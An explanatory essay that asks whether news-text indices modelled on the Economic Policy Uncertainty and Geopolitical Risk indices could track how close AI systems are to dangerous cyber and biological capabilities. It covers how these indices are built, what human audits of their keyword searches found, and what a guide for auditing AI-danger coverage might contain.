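# Can news-text indices measure how close dangerous AI capabilities are?

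## What a news-text index is and how the best-known ones are built

A news-text index is a time series computed from how often, or how strongly, news articles discuss a subject. Economists build such indices for conditions that can't be measured directly, such as how unsure firms are about future government policy or how much the danger of war threatens trade and investment. Two widely used examples are the Economic Policy Uncertainty (EPU) index, from Baker, Bloom and Davis's *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (2016), and the Geopolitical Risk (GPR) index, from Caldara and Iacoviello's *Measuring Geopolitical Risk* (2022). For both, a computer counts the articles in newspaper archives that contain certain words, divides that count by the total number of articles, and rescales the result so that the average over some past period is 100. Bloomberg and Reuters distribute the EPU index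 to customers including banks, hedge funds and policymakers.

An AI-danger index would be a news-text index built to show how close AI systems are to dangerous capabilities. News is an appealing source because newspapers come out every day and their archives go back decades, while much of the direct testing of AI systems happens inside the companies that build them. But the index would count articles about a danger rather than measure the danger itself. Such an index is hypothetical for now, so the older indices are the best guide to how one might behave.

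### Dangerous capabilities, and three meanings of "close"

A dangerous capability is an AI system's ability to do something that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out major cyberattacks or helping to make biological weapons. AI companies keep their own lists of these capabilities, and OpenAI's, set out in its *Preparedness Framework*, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a tracked capability must pose a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing risks, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

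The most advanced case is in cybersecurity. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By 1 September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. It released the model two days later, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first at the Critical level.

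Judgments about biology are less settled. Anthropic, another large developer, concluded in September 2026 that its Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level it labels CB-1. It also concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to make novel weapons. Anthropic wrote in July that, in AI research, Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its own scientists and engineers.

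"Close" can mean how many months remain until a system with the capability exists, how far today's best system is from a stated threshold on a test, or how likely it is that someone gets hurt.

A model's distance from a dangerous capability converts poorly into a date. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) gives two OpenAI scores on a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking contest in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. A straight line through those points reaches 100% by about the new year, but OpenAI did not place a model at its Critical threshold until the following September. That threshold concerns hardened real systems, which a practice exercise does not contain.

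Even distance is partly a matter of judgment. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new set of 20 recent flaws. It also relied on experts who tried the model against a hardened browser and operating system. There is less evidence for CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's reasoning about Mythos 5.1, recommends that the company develop new CB-2 tests with third parties. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had last introduced an automated one in May.

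The probability of harm depends not only on the model but also on who can use it, what they want, and how good the defences are. OpenAI released Astra because it believed its safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and it planned to open the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first. That judgment may be wrong, but by September the time remaining until this capability existed and the distance to the threshold were both zero, while the probability of a catastrophic attack was a separate quantity that no benchmark measures. A newspaper article warning that AI hacking is close might be about any of these three quantities, and a count of such articles combines them.

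### The EPU index, step by step

Baker and colleagues wanted to measure uncertainty about who will make economic policy, what they will decide and when, and how those decisions (or the failure to make any) will affect the economy. Nobody can observe this uncertainty directly. Social scientists call it a construct, meaning something that an index is intended to measure but that researchers can only infer from indirect evidence.

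The signs in this case come from ten US newspapers: the *New York Times*, *Wall Street Journal*, *Washington Post*, *USA Today*, *Chicago Tribune*, *Los Angeles Times*, *Boston Globe*, *San Francisco Chronicle*, *Dallas Morning News* and *Miami Herald*. For each paper and each month since January 1985, a search counts the articles that contain at least one word from every one of these groups:

- **Economy:** "economic" or "economy".
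- **Uncertainty:** "uncertain" or "uncertainty".
- **Policy:** "White House", "Congress", "Federal Reserve", "deficit", "regulation" or "legislation".

Close variants such as "regulatory" and "the Fed" also count, and the words can appear anywhere in the article. This is a keyword method: it classifies an article by whether it contains words from fixed lists. Baker and colleagues chose the policy words with the help of a human audit, in which trained students read thousands of articles and recorded what each was about.

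Requiring words from all three groups excludes most articles. Only about 0.5% of the articles in the ten papers contain both an economy word and an uncertainty word, before the policy requirement removes any. Heavy coverage of a political event therefore does not necessarily raise the index. When parts of the US government shut down between November 1995 and January 1996, newspapers ran more than 8,000 articles on the subject, but only 1% of them mentioned both the economy and uncertainty, and the index shows no large spike.

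Raw counts would mislead, because papers differ in size and print more in some months than in others. So Baker and colleagues divide each paper's matches by all the articles that the paper published that month. The quotient is a coverage share: the fraction of all articles in a period that count as being about the subject. Next they divide each paper's coverage share by its own standard deviation, a measure of how far the share usually strays from its average, so that a paper with wild swings does not drown out a steady one. Then they average across papers and rescale. In symbols, for newspaper *i* and month *t*:

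- Xᵢₜ = matching articles ÷ all articles
- Yᵢₜ = Xᵢₜ ÷ σᵢ, where σᵢ is the standard deviation of Xᵢₜ over 1985–2009
- Zₜ = the average of Yᵢₜ over the ten newspapers
- EPUₜ = 100 × Zₜ ÷ M, where M is the average of Zₜ over 1985–2009

An invented example with two newspapers shows the arithmetic. The lower half of the table repeats the month with twice as many matching articles.

| | Matching articles | All articles | Coverage share | Standard deviation in base period | Share ÷ deviation |
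|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 12 | 2,000 | 0.6% | 0.2 points | 3.0 |
| Paper B | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.25 points | 2.0 |
| Paper A, coverage doubled | 24 | 2,000 | 1.2% | 0.2 points | 6.0 |
| Paper B, coverage doubled | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.25 points | 4.0 |

In the original month, the average of 3.0 and 2.0 is 2.5. If the base-period average M is 2.0, the index is 100 × 2.5 ÷ 2.0 = 125, or 25% above that average.

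Now suppose that both editors decide their readers want more about economic policy, so they print twice as many matching articles and cut other stories to make room. Policy is exactly as uncertain as before, but the average becomes 5.0 and the index 250. The formula doesn't offset the change, because σᵢ and M come from the base period and stay fixed. A real doubling of uncertainty, faithfully reported, could produce the same 250, and readers couldn't tell the two cases apart from the number alone. The index can also fall when uncertainty hasn't changed. It drops to 62.5 if both papers double in size by adding recipes and football but print the same 12 and 5 matching articles as before.

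The formula also gives some articles more influence than others. One extra matching article would lift the index from 125 to about 131 if it ran in Paper A, but to 135 if it ran in Paper B, which is half the size. The World Bank's *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index (EPU)*, which reuses the formula, treats this as a problem because a single small newspaper can make the whole series volatile. It offers a version that weights each paper by its share of all the articles.

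Actual readings can be far from 100. The news-based US series, Baker, Bloom and Davis's *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index*, stood at 289.9 in December 2025 and 386.6 in January 2026. Coverage that January, after standardisation, was therefore nearly four times its 1985–2009 average. It does not follow that policy was four times as uncertain, because the scale has no unit of uncertainty behind it, only a ratio of present coverage to past coverage. (A second monthly series, Baker, Bloom and Davis's *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for United States*, combines three kinds of component and stood at 265.5 in the same month. The two are easy to confuse.)

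Baker, Bloom and Davis also publish a daily index, *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for United States*. It draws on about 1,500 US newspapers in the Newsbank archive, because ten papers would yield too few matches each day. Its monthly averages have a correlation of 0.85 with the ten-paper index, where 1 would mean that the two move in perfect step. Daily values vary much more. The index was 194.8 on Friday 4 September 2026, 709.6 on the Sunday and 263.5 on the Tuesday. That was the Labor Day weekend, so a change in what papers print over a holiday may account for some of the jump. Papers also enter and leave the archive, and Baker and colleagues warn that the changing mix could distort the daily index over long periods.

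For some foreign newspapers, the search platform did not provide a count of all articles. Baker and colleagues instead divided by the number of articles containing the word "today", which they considered common and neutral.

### The GPR index: words near other words

Caldara and Iacoviello follow the same principle with a more elaborate search. In their 2021 slides for *Measuring Geopolitical Risk*, they define geopolitical risk as "the threat, realization, and escalation of adverse events associated with wars, terrorism" and tensions between states or political actors that disturb peaceful relations. Their index is proportional to the share of all articles that mention such events.

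The index's website, which Caldara and Iacoviello updated in November 2026, has a series from ten newspapers that starts in 1985, one from three newspapers that starts in 1900, and separate indices for 44 countries. Of the ten papers, listed in their *Online Appendix* (2021), six are American, three are British and one is Canadian. For the denominator, they count only articles that contain all the words "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "at" and "in", which screens out one-line items and stray headlines.

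The main difference from the EPU search is a proximity rule. In most of the search categories, a word for a geopolitical event or actor must appear within two words of a word for risk or action. The phrase "threat of war" meets this rule, but "war" in an article's first paragraph and "threat" in its tenth are too far apart to match. The table gives a few of the words in each category.

| Category | One of these… | …with one of these | How near | Series |
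|---|---|---|---|---|
| War threats | war, conflict, coup | risk, fear, threat | within two words | threats |
| Threats to peace | peace, truce, treaty | reject, boycott, disrupt | within two words | threats |
| Military build-ups | troops, missile, weapon | blockade, embargo, sanction | same article | threats |
| Nuclear threats | nuclear war, atomic bomb | risk, fear, threat | same article | threats |
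| Terrorist threats | terrorist, guerrilla, hostage | risk, fear, threat | within two words | threats |
| Start of a war | war, revolution, uprising | began, outbreak, declare | within two words | acts |
| Escalation of a war | army, troops, rebels | invasion, raid, attack | within two words | acts |
| Terrorist acts | terrorist, guerrilla, hostage | bomb, kill, hijack | within two words | acts |

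To choose search words, Caldara and Iacoviello compared *New York Times* front pages on days when a banner headline announced geopolitical trouble with front pages in general. "Crisis" appeared about six times as often on the days with those headlines. They also tried a cruder index that counts any article containing "geopolitics", "war", "military" or "terrorism". That index is nearly as high in March 1991, when the Gulf War was over, as in January 1991, when the war began, because newspapers ran so many articles about the aftermath, whereas the published index is much lower in March.

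The index also excludes any article that contains "movie", "museum", "anniversary", "obituary", "book", "sport", "history" or any of a dozen or so other words. Caldara and Iacoviello added this list after noticing that newspapers had come to devote more space to arts, sport and entertainment, where the vocabulary of war is also used. Without the exclusions, the index would drift slightly upward over the century for that reason alone. However, the list also excludes a report on a real missile threat if it mentions the history of the dispute.

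*The AI-GPR Index* (Iacoviello and Tong, 2026) rebuilds the keyword index from three newspapers back to 1960, sets its 1985–2019 average to 100, and reports that about 3.3% of articles meet the search criteria. The rebuilt index serves as a comparison for the paper's own AI-GPR index, in which a language model reads and scores the articles. The "AI" in that name refers to the method, and the index measures geopolitical risk, not risk from AI. The rebuilt keyword index uses a slightly different search string from the 2021 version, as it also excludes articles that contain "real estate", "mafia", "trial" or "tax". Caldara and Iacoviello had already revised their *Geopolitical Risk (GPR) Index* in October 2021. Before then, it used eleven newspapers, six groups of words and a different base period. Recent values also change slightly after publication because some newspapers reach the database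 late.

Caldara and Iacoviello publish the first five categories as a threats series and the last three as an acts series, and they point out that threats can rise when no act follows. *The Pricing of Geopolitical Tensions over a Century*, a paper on financial markets, treats the threats series as a record of expectations about future events and the acts series as a record of events that happened. An AI-danger index would have to resemble the threats series, since it would be meant to register something before it occurs. But "expectations" is an interpretation, because the search looks for words such as "war" near "fear", and it also counts mentions of troops and an embargo as threats when the embargo is already in force.

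The overall index deliberately combines several quantities. According to Caldara and Iacoviello, a higher value can mean that more bad events are under way, that future ones are more probable, or that people expect future ones to be worse. Combining these may do no harm when an economist wants to know whether danger abroad depresses investment, but it would be a serious defect for estimating how much time is left before a capability arrives.

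### From the world to the page to the number

Keith, O'Connor and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty over Uncertainty*, drew a causal diagram of the assumptions behind the EPU index, and it fits any index of this type. The diagram starts with U\*, the real amount of policy uncertainty in the world, which nobody observes. U\* affects X, what newspapers report, through media production, in which journalists learn what they can from their sources and editors decide which topics to publish. A text search then turns X into U, the published number. Keith and colleagues object that Baker and colleagues tested for political bias in newspapers but otherwise largely ignored media production.

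When the two editors doubled their coverage, X changed but U\* did not. Caldara and Iacoviello concede that something similar may have happened to their own index, whose high level in the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001 may reflect public fear more than actual risk. Other possibilities they list include rival news crowding out geopolitics and newspapers tending to print what their readers are passionate about.

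If U\* represents the abilities of AI systems, the chain gets longer, because somebody first has to test a system and the company that owns it has to decide whether to tell anyone. OpenAI ran its evaluations of Astra over a few days, reached its conclusion on the evening of 6 August 2026, and published the next day. The delay was short because the company chose to publish quickly. If it had not published, there would have been no announcement to report, and the article count could not have reflected the result, however good the search terms. The count also cannot reflect an ability that nobody has yet thought to test.

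Keith and colleagues place H\*, the public's perception of uncertainty, on another branch of the diagram, between U\* and the economy (M). If people believe that policy has become more uncertain, they may postpone hiring or spending, which slows the economy even if they are wrong. An index that tracks perception could therefore predict investment and employment quite well but measure actual policy uncertainty poorly. Keith and colleagues argue that perception may be the more important thing to measure.

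This is almost convenient for economists, because the belief alone can do the damage. But whether an AI model can write a working attack on a browser does not depend on how many people fear that it can. Public alarm may well change the probability of harm later, through regulation, funding or better defences. But a finding that an AI-danger index predicts, for example, share prices or demand for regulation would mainly be evidence about H\*. It would show that people respond to what they read about AI, or to whatever prompted the coverage, but not whether the coverage had followed the capability.

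### Sorting articles correctly and measuring the right thing

A news-text index can fail in two ways. The computer may misclassify articles, or it may classify them correctly but produce a series that does not track the thing of interest. Carlson and Dell (2025), in *A Unifying Framework for Robust and Efficient Inference with Unstructured Data*, make this distinction precise. They say researchers should begin with a construct definition, a criterion exact enough that a person could apply it to an article and get an answer, such as a rubric for whether an article discusses economic policy uncertainty. Observational validity is how accurately the computer applies that definition. Researchers can check it with a validation sample, a randomly drawn set of articles that people have labelled carefully. Labelled articles cannot show whether the resulting measure captures the underlying policy uncertainty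 well enough for the purpose, and Carlson and Dell say researchers must defend that separately.

Construct validity is the degree to which an index measures what it is meant to measure and not something else. It differs from reliability, which Keith and colleagues describe as whether a measurement can be repeated. A keyword count is reliable in this sense, since the same search of the same archive returns the same figure every time, but it may still miss part of what it should cover. Keith and colleagues give the example of a sentence stating that "it remains unclear" whether the government will introduce hiring incentives for small firms. The sentence expresses policy uncertainty but contains neither of the two uncertainty words, so it does not help its article get counted.

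For AI, a relevant article might be defined as one stating that an AI system can, or soon will, help a person without expert training make a biological weapon. Suppose a classifier labels every article in a large validation sample correctly, so its observational validity is excellent. Then a film about such a weapon opens and a well-known scientist gives a string of interviews, and the coverage share triples in a month although no company has trained a new model. The classifier still labels every article correctly, but the index is wrong by a factor of three as a measure of how close the capability is.

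Checking the index against ground truth, a record of the thing itself made independently of the index, would expose the mistake. Baker and colleagues have no such record for policy uncertainty, so they compare their index with other indirect measures, such as the stock-market volatility that investors expect. Someone building an AI-danger index would have some ground truth, because the capture-the-flag scores of 27% and 76% came from running the models and did not depend on news coverage. But those scores record distance on only one exercise. The date on which a capability will arrive can be recorded only once it has arrived, and test scores don't measure the probability of harm.

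## What human readers found when they checked the articles

The simplest way to test a keyword method is a human audit, in which researchers compare the computer's labels with those of trained readers. The computer may count an article about something else (a false positive) or miss one it should have counted (a false negative). Precision is the share of counted articles that are about the subject, and recall is the share of articles about the subject that the computer counts.

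### The EPU audit

Baker and colleagues spent six months designing their audit and another eighteen running it, with teams of University of Chicago students as readers. They first worked out the criteria on a few hundred articles, read mostly in batches of 50. They then ran a pilot on 2,000 articles, giving about a fifth of them to more than one reader and holding weekly meetings about the difficult ones. They used this experience to write a 65-page guide. For example, under the guide, an article that describes future tax revenue as uncertain counts only if it attributes the uncertainty at least partly to policy choices, rather than to economic conditions alone.

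The full audit used newly recruited students, each of whom practised on at least 100 articles before starting. They read 12,009 articles from 1900 to 2012, which were chosen at random within each newspaper and month. The articles came from eight of the ten papers, because the full text of the *Boston Globe* and *USA Today* was unavailable. They were presented in random order so that a reader who grew stricter with practice would not bias comparisons between decades. About a quarter of the articles went to more than one reader.

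The students' answers also determined which policy words the computer would look for. When students marked an article as being about policy uncertainty, they noted the policy words in the relevant passage, and 15 words came up often in articles from 1985 onward. Baker and colleagues had the computer label the sample using each of the roughly 32,000 possible lists of four or more of these words, and kept the list with the lowest sum of false positive and false negative rates. "Tax" was one of the 15 but was not on the final list, because it can flag articles that have nothing to do with policy. For example, a *New York Times* report on Treasury prices from February 1991 discusses economic uncertainty and mentions taxable and tax-exempt securities, but contains nothing about policy.

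They then built a second index from the students' answers. For each quarter from 1985 to 2012, they took the share of sampled articles that the students had marked as being about policy uncertainty and multiplied it by the frequency, in the ten newspapers, of articles containing the economy and uncertainty words. This index has a correlation of 0.86 with the same calculation done from the computer's labels, or 0.93 with annual data from 1900 to 2010. The two series diverge in places, and the students' version rises more during the dispute over the US debt ceiling in the summer of 2011. But the gap between them is almost uncorrelated with economic growth (−0.02). This matters to economists because a computer that overcounted in recessions would make policy uncertainty look more harmful than it is.

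The 0.86 correlation somewhat overstates how closely the students and the computer agree, because both series are scaled by how many articles contain the economy and uncertainty words. Suppose that in each of two successive quarters the students mark 40% of the sampled articles and the computer marks 50%, but newspapers print twice as many articles with those words in the second quarter. Both series double, although the students and the computer still differ by 10 percentage points. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison incorporates the computer's selection of these articles. A stricter test would correlate the share marked by the students with the share marked by the computer.

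The students also recorded what kind of uncertainty each article described. Of the articles they marked, 68% discussed what the government would do or when, 47% the economic effects of policy, and 10% who would be making the decisions. An article could fall into more than one category. The share about who would be making the decisions triples in presidential election years, so the index can be at the same level in two periods when people are worried about rather different things.

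Only 5% of the marked articles were mainly about uncertainty going down. Editors evidently don't find that newsworthy, so the index falls mainly when newspapers stop writing about the subject. This may be a fair signal of policy uncertainty, since a settled budget dispute does drop out of the news. It would be a poor signal for an AI-danger index, because an AI system that can break into hardened computers can still do so after reporters have moved on.

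### Why wrong labels can still give a good average

The keyword rule classifies individual articles much less accurately than a correlation of 0.86 might suggest. Keith and colleagues ran it on 687 of the audited articles from 2007 to 2012 and compared its labels with the original readers'. Its precision was 61% and its recall 69%, and it mislabelled three in ten articles.

An index can be accurate despite these errors because it uses only the number of articles, not which ones they are. Suppose 40 of 100 articles are about policy uncertainty. The computer finds 28 of them, misses 12, and wrongly counts 12 others. It makes 24 mistakes, but its total of 40 is correct. In the real test, the two kinds of error also nearly balanced. Dividing recall by precision gives the ratio of articles counted to articles that should have been counted, and 0.69 ÷ 0.61 is 1.13, an excess of 13%. If that percentage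 is the same every month, rescaling the series to an average of 100 removes the excess.

Errors that change over time don't cancel out. If journalists adopt new vocabulary and the computer's recall drops from 70% to 35%, with no change in false positives, the index falls even though coverage has stayed the same. Baker and colleagues' policy words are fairly safe from this problem, since "deficit" and "Federal Reserve" have meant much the same thing since 1985. The language of AI has changed within a few years, and new names for systems and techniques keep appearing. An audit of AI coverage would therefore need people to read enough articles from each year to show whether precision and recall are holding steady.

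### The articles that nobody read

The Chicago sample was drawn from articles that contained both an economy word and an uncertainty word, because only one article in 200 does. A random sample of 12,009 from everything the newspapers printed would have included about 60 such articles, far too few for choosing policy words.

The recall of 69% applies only to articles that had passed the first two tests. Suppose that newspapers print 1,000 articles about policy uncertainty and that 600 of them contain both an economy word and an uncertainty word. The computer catches 69% of the 600, or 414, so its recall across all 1,000 is 41%. The figure of 600 is invented, and the real one cannot be worked out from the audit. Baker and colleagues also did not choose the economy and uncertainty words by the kind of search that produced the policy list.

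The students' index misses the same articles. If reporters in a tense month prefer "unclear" or "turmoil" to "uncertain", the students never read those articles, and the multiplier leaves them out of both series. The two series could stay highly correlated even though both missed the episode.

### How far the readers agreed with one another

An audit treats human judgment as the standard, so it matters whether a second reader would have given the same answer. Keith and colleagues checked this using the original readings. They counted 13,797 articles in the audit files and found that 16% had more than one reader, while Baker and colleagues report 12,009 articles and put that share at "about one quarter". The files may include some articles from outside the main audit, since the Chicago team reviewed more than 15,000 over all phases of the project.

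Where two students had read the same article, they agreed 80% of the time. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck. The students answered yes to about 43% of the articles, and two people guessing at that rate would disagree on 49% of them (2 × 0.43 × 0.57) and agree on the other 51%. A statistic called Krippendorff's alpha allows for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

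The agreement score here is 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.49, or roughly 0.6, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than guessing. Keith and colleagues report 0.60 and call the result moderate. The computer's performance looks better in light of this result, because even two trained students agreed only about four times in five.

Students may also have differed in how readily they marked an article as being about policy uncertainty. Among the eight who read more than 1,000 articles each, the share marked this way ranged from 35% to nearly 46%. They did not all read the same articles, so differences between the articles may explain some of that spread.

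Keith and colleagues then gave 37 of the original articles to ten new readers, a mix of professional analysts and doctoral students. The Chicago readers had been unanimous on 19 of these articles and divided on 18. The new readers agreed little with one another on either group, with an alpha of 0.21 on the unanimous articles and 0.27 on the divided ones. Across all pairings of a new answer with an old one, the two matched 70% of the time for the unanimous articles and 50% for the divided ones.

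They take this as preliminary evidence that the language itself is ambiguous. The comparison of 70% with 50% is weaker than it looks, though. When one student said yes to an article and another said no, any new answer had to match one of them, so a figure close to 50% was almost guaranteed. The new readers also had only brief instructions and a handful of examples, while the Chicago students had 65 pages of instructions, practice articles and weekly meetings. With 37 articles, it is impossible to tell how much of the disagreement came from the texts and how much from the training.

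The individual articles are better evidence of ambiguity. In one, a Florida business leader urges regulators to let the telephone company AT&T buy its rival T-Mobile. The article doesn't describe anything as uncertain, but urging regulators makes little sense if the outcome is settled. Two of the five readers counted it. Another article reports that share prices fell because investors feared the Federal Reserve would act against inflation. The investors could have been uncertain about policy, or they could simply have expected a policy they didn't want. The readers again split two to three. A stricter guide would make such answers more uniform, but partly because someone would have decided for the readers whether articles like the merger one count.

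### The geopolitical audit and the missing articles

Caldara and Iacoviello checked a random sample of 2,400 articles that their search had flagged, and judged that 79% discussed high or rising geopolitical tension. The false positives included articles about past events and people's experiences of them. They then read 585 articles that the search had not flagged, and found that 2.6% were relevant.

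Iacoviello and Tong report that the search flags 3.3% of articles, that 21% of the flagged articles are not relevant, and that 2.6% of the unflagged ones are. Even a 2.6% rate means many missed articles, because most articles are unflagged. For 10,000 articles, these rates give the following counts.

| | About geopolitical risk | About something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 261 | 69 | 330 |
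| Not flagged | 251 | 9,419 | 9,670 |
| Total | 512 | 9,488 | 10,000 |

Iacoviello and Tong use the figures to infer that about 5.1% of all articles are really about geopolitical risk. The same figures also imply a recall of 261 ÷ 512, or about 51%, so the search misses almost as many relevant articles as it finds.

Even 51% is probably too high an estimate of recall, because Caldara and Iacoviello drew the 585 articles from those containing none of the words "geopolitics", "war", "military" and "terrorism". Many unflagged articles do contain one of those words, and they are much more likely to be relevant. A lesser problem is that only about 15 of the 585 articles (2.6%) were relevant, so the true rate could easily lie anywhere between 1.6% and 4.2%, which would put recall between 63% and 39%.

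The same appendix allows a rough correction. In a typical month of 10,000 articles, about 1,600 contain at least one of the four words, and readers judged 33% of such articles relevant, or 528. If 2.6% of the other 8,400 are also relevant, the total is about 746. The historical index flags 3.6% of all articles, or 360, and at 79% precision about 284 of those are relevant. Its recall is therefore about 38%.

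A second estimate of the published search's recall gives nearly the same result. Caldara and Iacoviello tried a looser search, in which the two kinds of word could appear anywhere in the article instead of within two words of each other. It flagged 12.7% of articles, and readers found 60% of a sample of 500 to be relevant, so this search alone finds about 762 relevant articles in every 10,000. If the published search finds 284, its recall can hardly be above 37%. The proximity rule raises precision from 60% to 79% but leaves out most of the relevant coverage.

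Despite this, an index that Caldara and Iacoviello built from human readings of 7,365 articles has a correlation of 0.93 with the historical series. A search that consistently finds three or four articles in ten can track the rises and falls well. But the readers again saw only articles containing one of the four words, and the series covers two world wars, when almost any count of war news would rise sharply.

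In one check that used no search words, research assistants scored the headlines on 44,000 front pages of the *New York Times* from 1900 to 2019: 0 for no geopolitical tension, 1 for a lesser headline, 2 for the lead story and 5 for a banner across the page. On about 1,000 pages that more than one assistant scored, 85% of the scores were identical. The correlation with the keyword index is 0.86 for 1900–1959 but only 0.58 for 1960–2019. Front pages and whole newspapers measure slightly different things, so error doesn't explain all of the disagreement. But the agreement is clearly weaker in the later period, which had no world war, and an AI-danger index would have no episode of that size to strengthen its agreement with human scores.

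### A Polish audit from 2026

*Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (Landowska, Kłopotek and Zhang, 2026) applies the EPU method to six Polish newspapers, and its audit is a good guide to how economists now do these checks. Three readers checked 600 articles. The computer had flagged 480 of them but not the other 120, which contained the economy and uncertainty words but no policy word. The two groups were shuffled together, and the readers saw only the text and basic bibliographic details, so the computer's classifications could not influence them. For 120 of the 600 articles, two people read each article independently and the third settled any disagreement.

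Precision was 70.2% (95% confidence interval 66.0% to 74.1%), but it varied widely between newspapers. In *Parkiet*, a financial daily, 87.5% of the flagged articles were correct, compared with only 40% in *Gazeta Wyborcza*, a general newspaper. Because the index gives every available paper equal weight after standardisation, a paper whose matches are mostly wrong counts as much as one whose matches are nearly all right.

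Precision also varied over time, from 79.7% in 2000–2007 to 66.3% in 2008–2014. If the number of genuine articles and the recall stayed the same, a drop of that size would raise the count by a fifth. The decline may not be real, because the confidence intervals overlap and the mix of newspapers changed between the periods, but averaging cannot remove this kind of drift.

The readers recorded a reason for each of the 143 false positives. In 42%, the uncertainty had nothing to do with economic policy, as in an article about how investors behaved during the pandemic. In 40%, the policy words belonged to some other field. In 8%, all three elements were present but unconnected. Under the guide, an article that discusses economic uncertainty in one place and government policy in another counts only if it links them.

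Pairs of readers agreed on 87.5% of the 120 articles that had two readers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.74 overall and ranged from 0.47 to 0.90 across individual pairs. Landowska and colleagues also asked readers to rate their confidence on a three-point scale. Pairs agreed on 96% of articles when both readers were fully confident, but on 69% when at least one called the article a hard case. This supports the suspicion that some articles are unclear.

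Landowska and colleagues don't report recall, because 120 near misses are too few for a reliable estimate. They also warn that they used these same 600 articles to help choose their word list, so a revised list would need a fresh sample. Their first list, which included words for risk and crisis, flagged 8.9% of nearly two million articles, compared with 1.2% for the published list. The first list did worse on the audit sample, but that sample came only from the 27,411 articles that contained the published list's economy and uncertainty words. The first list had flagged about 150,000 other articles that the audit's readers could not have seen. Nobody knows how many of those were false alarms and how many were about policy uncertainty but used different words. The Chicago audit had left the same gap ten years earlier.

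### An audit for articles about AI danger

An AI-danger index would need a guide of its own, and the first thing to write is the question. It might be: *Does the article state or clearly imply that an AI system can now, or will soon be able to, carry out a major cyberattack or help someone without expert training to make a biological or chemical weapon?* A brief mention would be enough for a yes, as it is in the EPU guides. For each yes, readers would then fill in four more fields:

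- what the article means by "close": a date, a distance from some threshold, or the chance that people get hurt;
- what the claim rests on: opinion, a company's statement, or a test whose result the article gives;
- whether the article describes the danger as nearer, further off or unchanged;
- how confident the reader is, from 1 to 3.

The extra fields matter because a yes alone would group together articles that differ in important ways. Three invented but ordinary kinds of article show the problem.

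A newspaper columnist writes that within two years any angry teenager will be able to make a virus with a chatbot, but names no model and cites no test. The column is a clear yes under the question above, and readers would probably agree on that with high confidence, but it provides almost no evidence about what AI systems can do. Excluding such columns would make the index less sensitive to pundits, but the guide would then need a rule for how much evidence an article must contain, and readers would start to disagree about that instead.

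The second article covers a company's warning about its own model. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the "Critical" level of cyber ability in Astra. A careful reader could have coded this news either way, since "cannot rule out" is weaker than "can". The guide needs a rule for such articles, and the most sensible one is probably to count them and record the company as the source. The company knows more about the model than anyone else, but it may also have reasons to sound cautious or to make its product sound powerful. If 50 newspapers cover one announcement, a computer that labels every article correctly will count 50 articles, and the audit would find no errors.

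The last and most awkward case is an article that only reports a test result. A trade publication might report, for example, that a model's score on a capture-the-flag exercise has risen from 27% to 76% in three months. An expert would see a warning in those numbers, but the article doesn't mention danger, so readers have to make the connection themselves, much as they did with the Florida merger piece. A strict rule like the Polish one, which requires the article itself to make the link, would exclude it. The index would then include the columnist's guess and omit the measurement. A looser rule would let the measurement in, but the decision would depend on how much each reader knows about AI, so readers would agree less often.

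Sampling should be easier than it was for policy uncertainty. A reporter can describe uncertainty without using the word, but can hardly write about an AI danger without mentioning AI, a chatbot or a system by name. Researchers could therefore sample from all articles containing any such term, whether or not the index flagged them, and have readers check a few hundred of the rest to confirm that few relevant ones were missed. They could use one batch of readings to choose the search words and a separate batch to measure errors. They could also use the labels from the second batch to correct the index statistically.

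At least two people should read every article in the second batch, or a large random part of it, without seeing the computer's classification. Raw agreement is misleading when relevant articles are rare. If two people read 1,000 articles and each marks 10 as relevant, but never the same 10, they still agree on 980 articles, or 98%. Kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance, is about −0.01. The audit should report a chance-adjusted figure for every field and every year, because readers might easily agree that an article is about AI hacking but hardly agree at all on whether it makes the danger sound nearer.

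Even if every reader agreed and the computer matched them on every article in every year, this would show only that the index correctly classifies what articles report. The readers in Chicago judged whether a journalist had written that American policy was uncertain in a given month, not whether it was. An auditor of AI coverage can likewise confirm that an article reports a model breaking into a hardened browser, but finding out whether the model can do this requires running it.

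## Where keyword matching fails and what language models repair

Most keyword-search mistakes come from ignoring context. A language model can use context, so it avoids many of these mistakes, but it also makes some that a keyword search cannot.

### How word lists go wrong

Keyword matching can fail when a word has more than one meaning. A report that the president has "declared war on inflation" satisfies the GPR search's rule for the start of a war, because "war" is within two words of "declared". The search excludes articles containing "price war" or "cancer", presumably to remove such metaphors, but nobody can list every metaphor in advance. AI vocabulary is unusually ambiguous. Veterinarians abbreviate avian influenza to "AI", so a search for "AI" near "virus" would pick up reports of outbreaks on poultry farms. "Agent", "model" and "training" all have older uses, Claude is also a first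 name, Gemini is a sign of the zodiac, and Astra is a car model.

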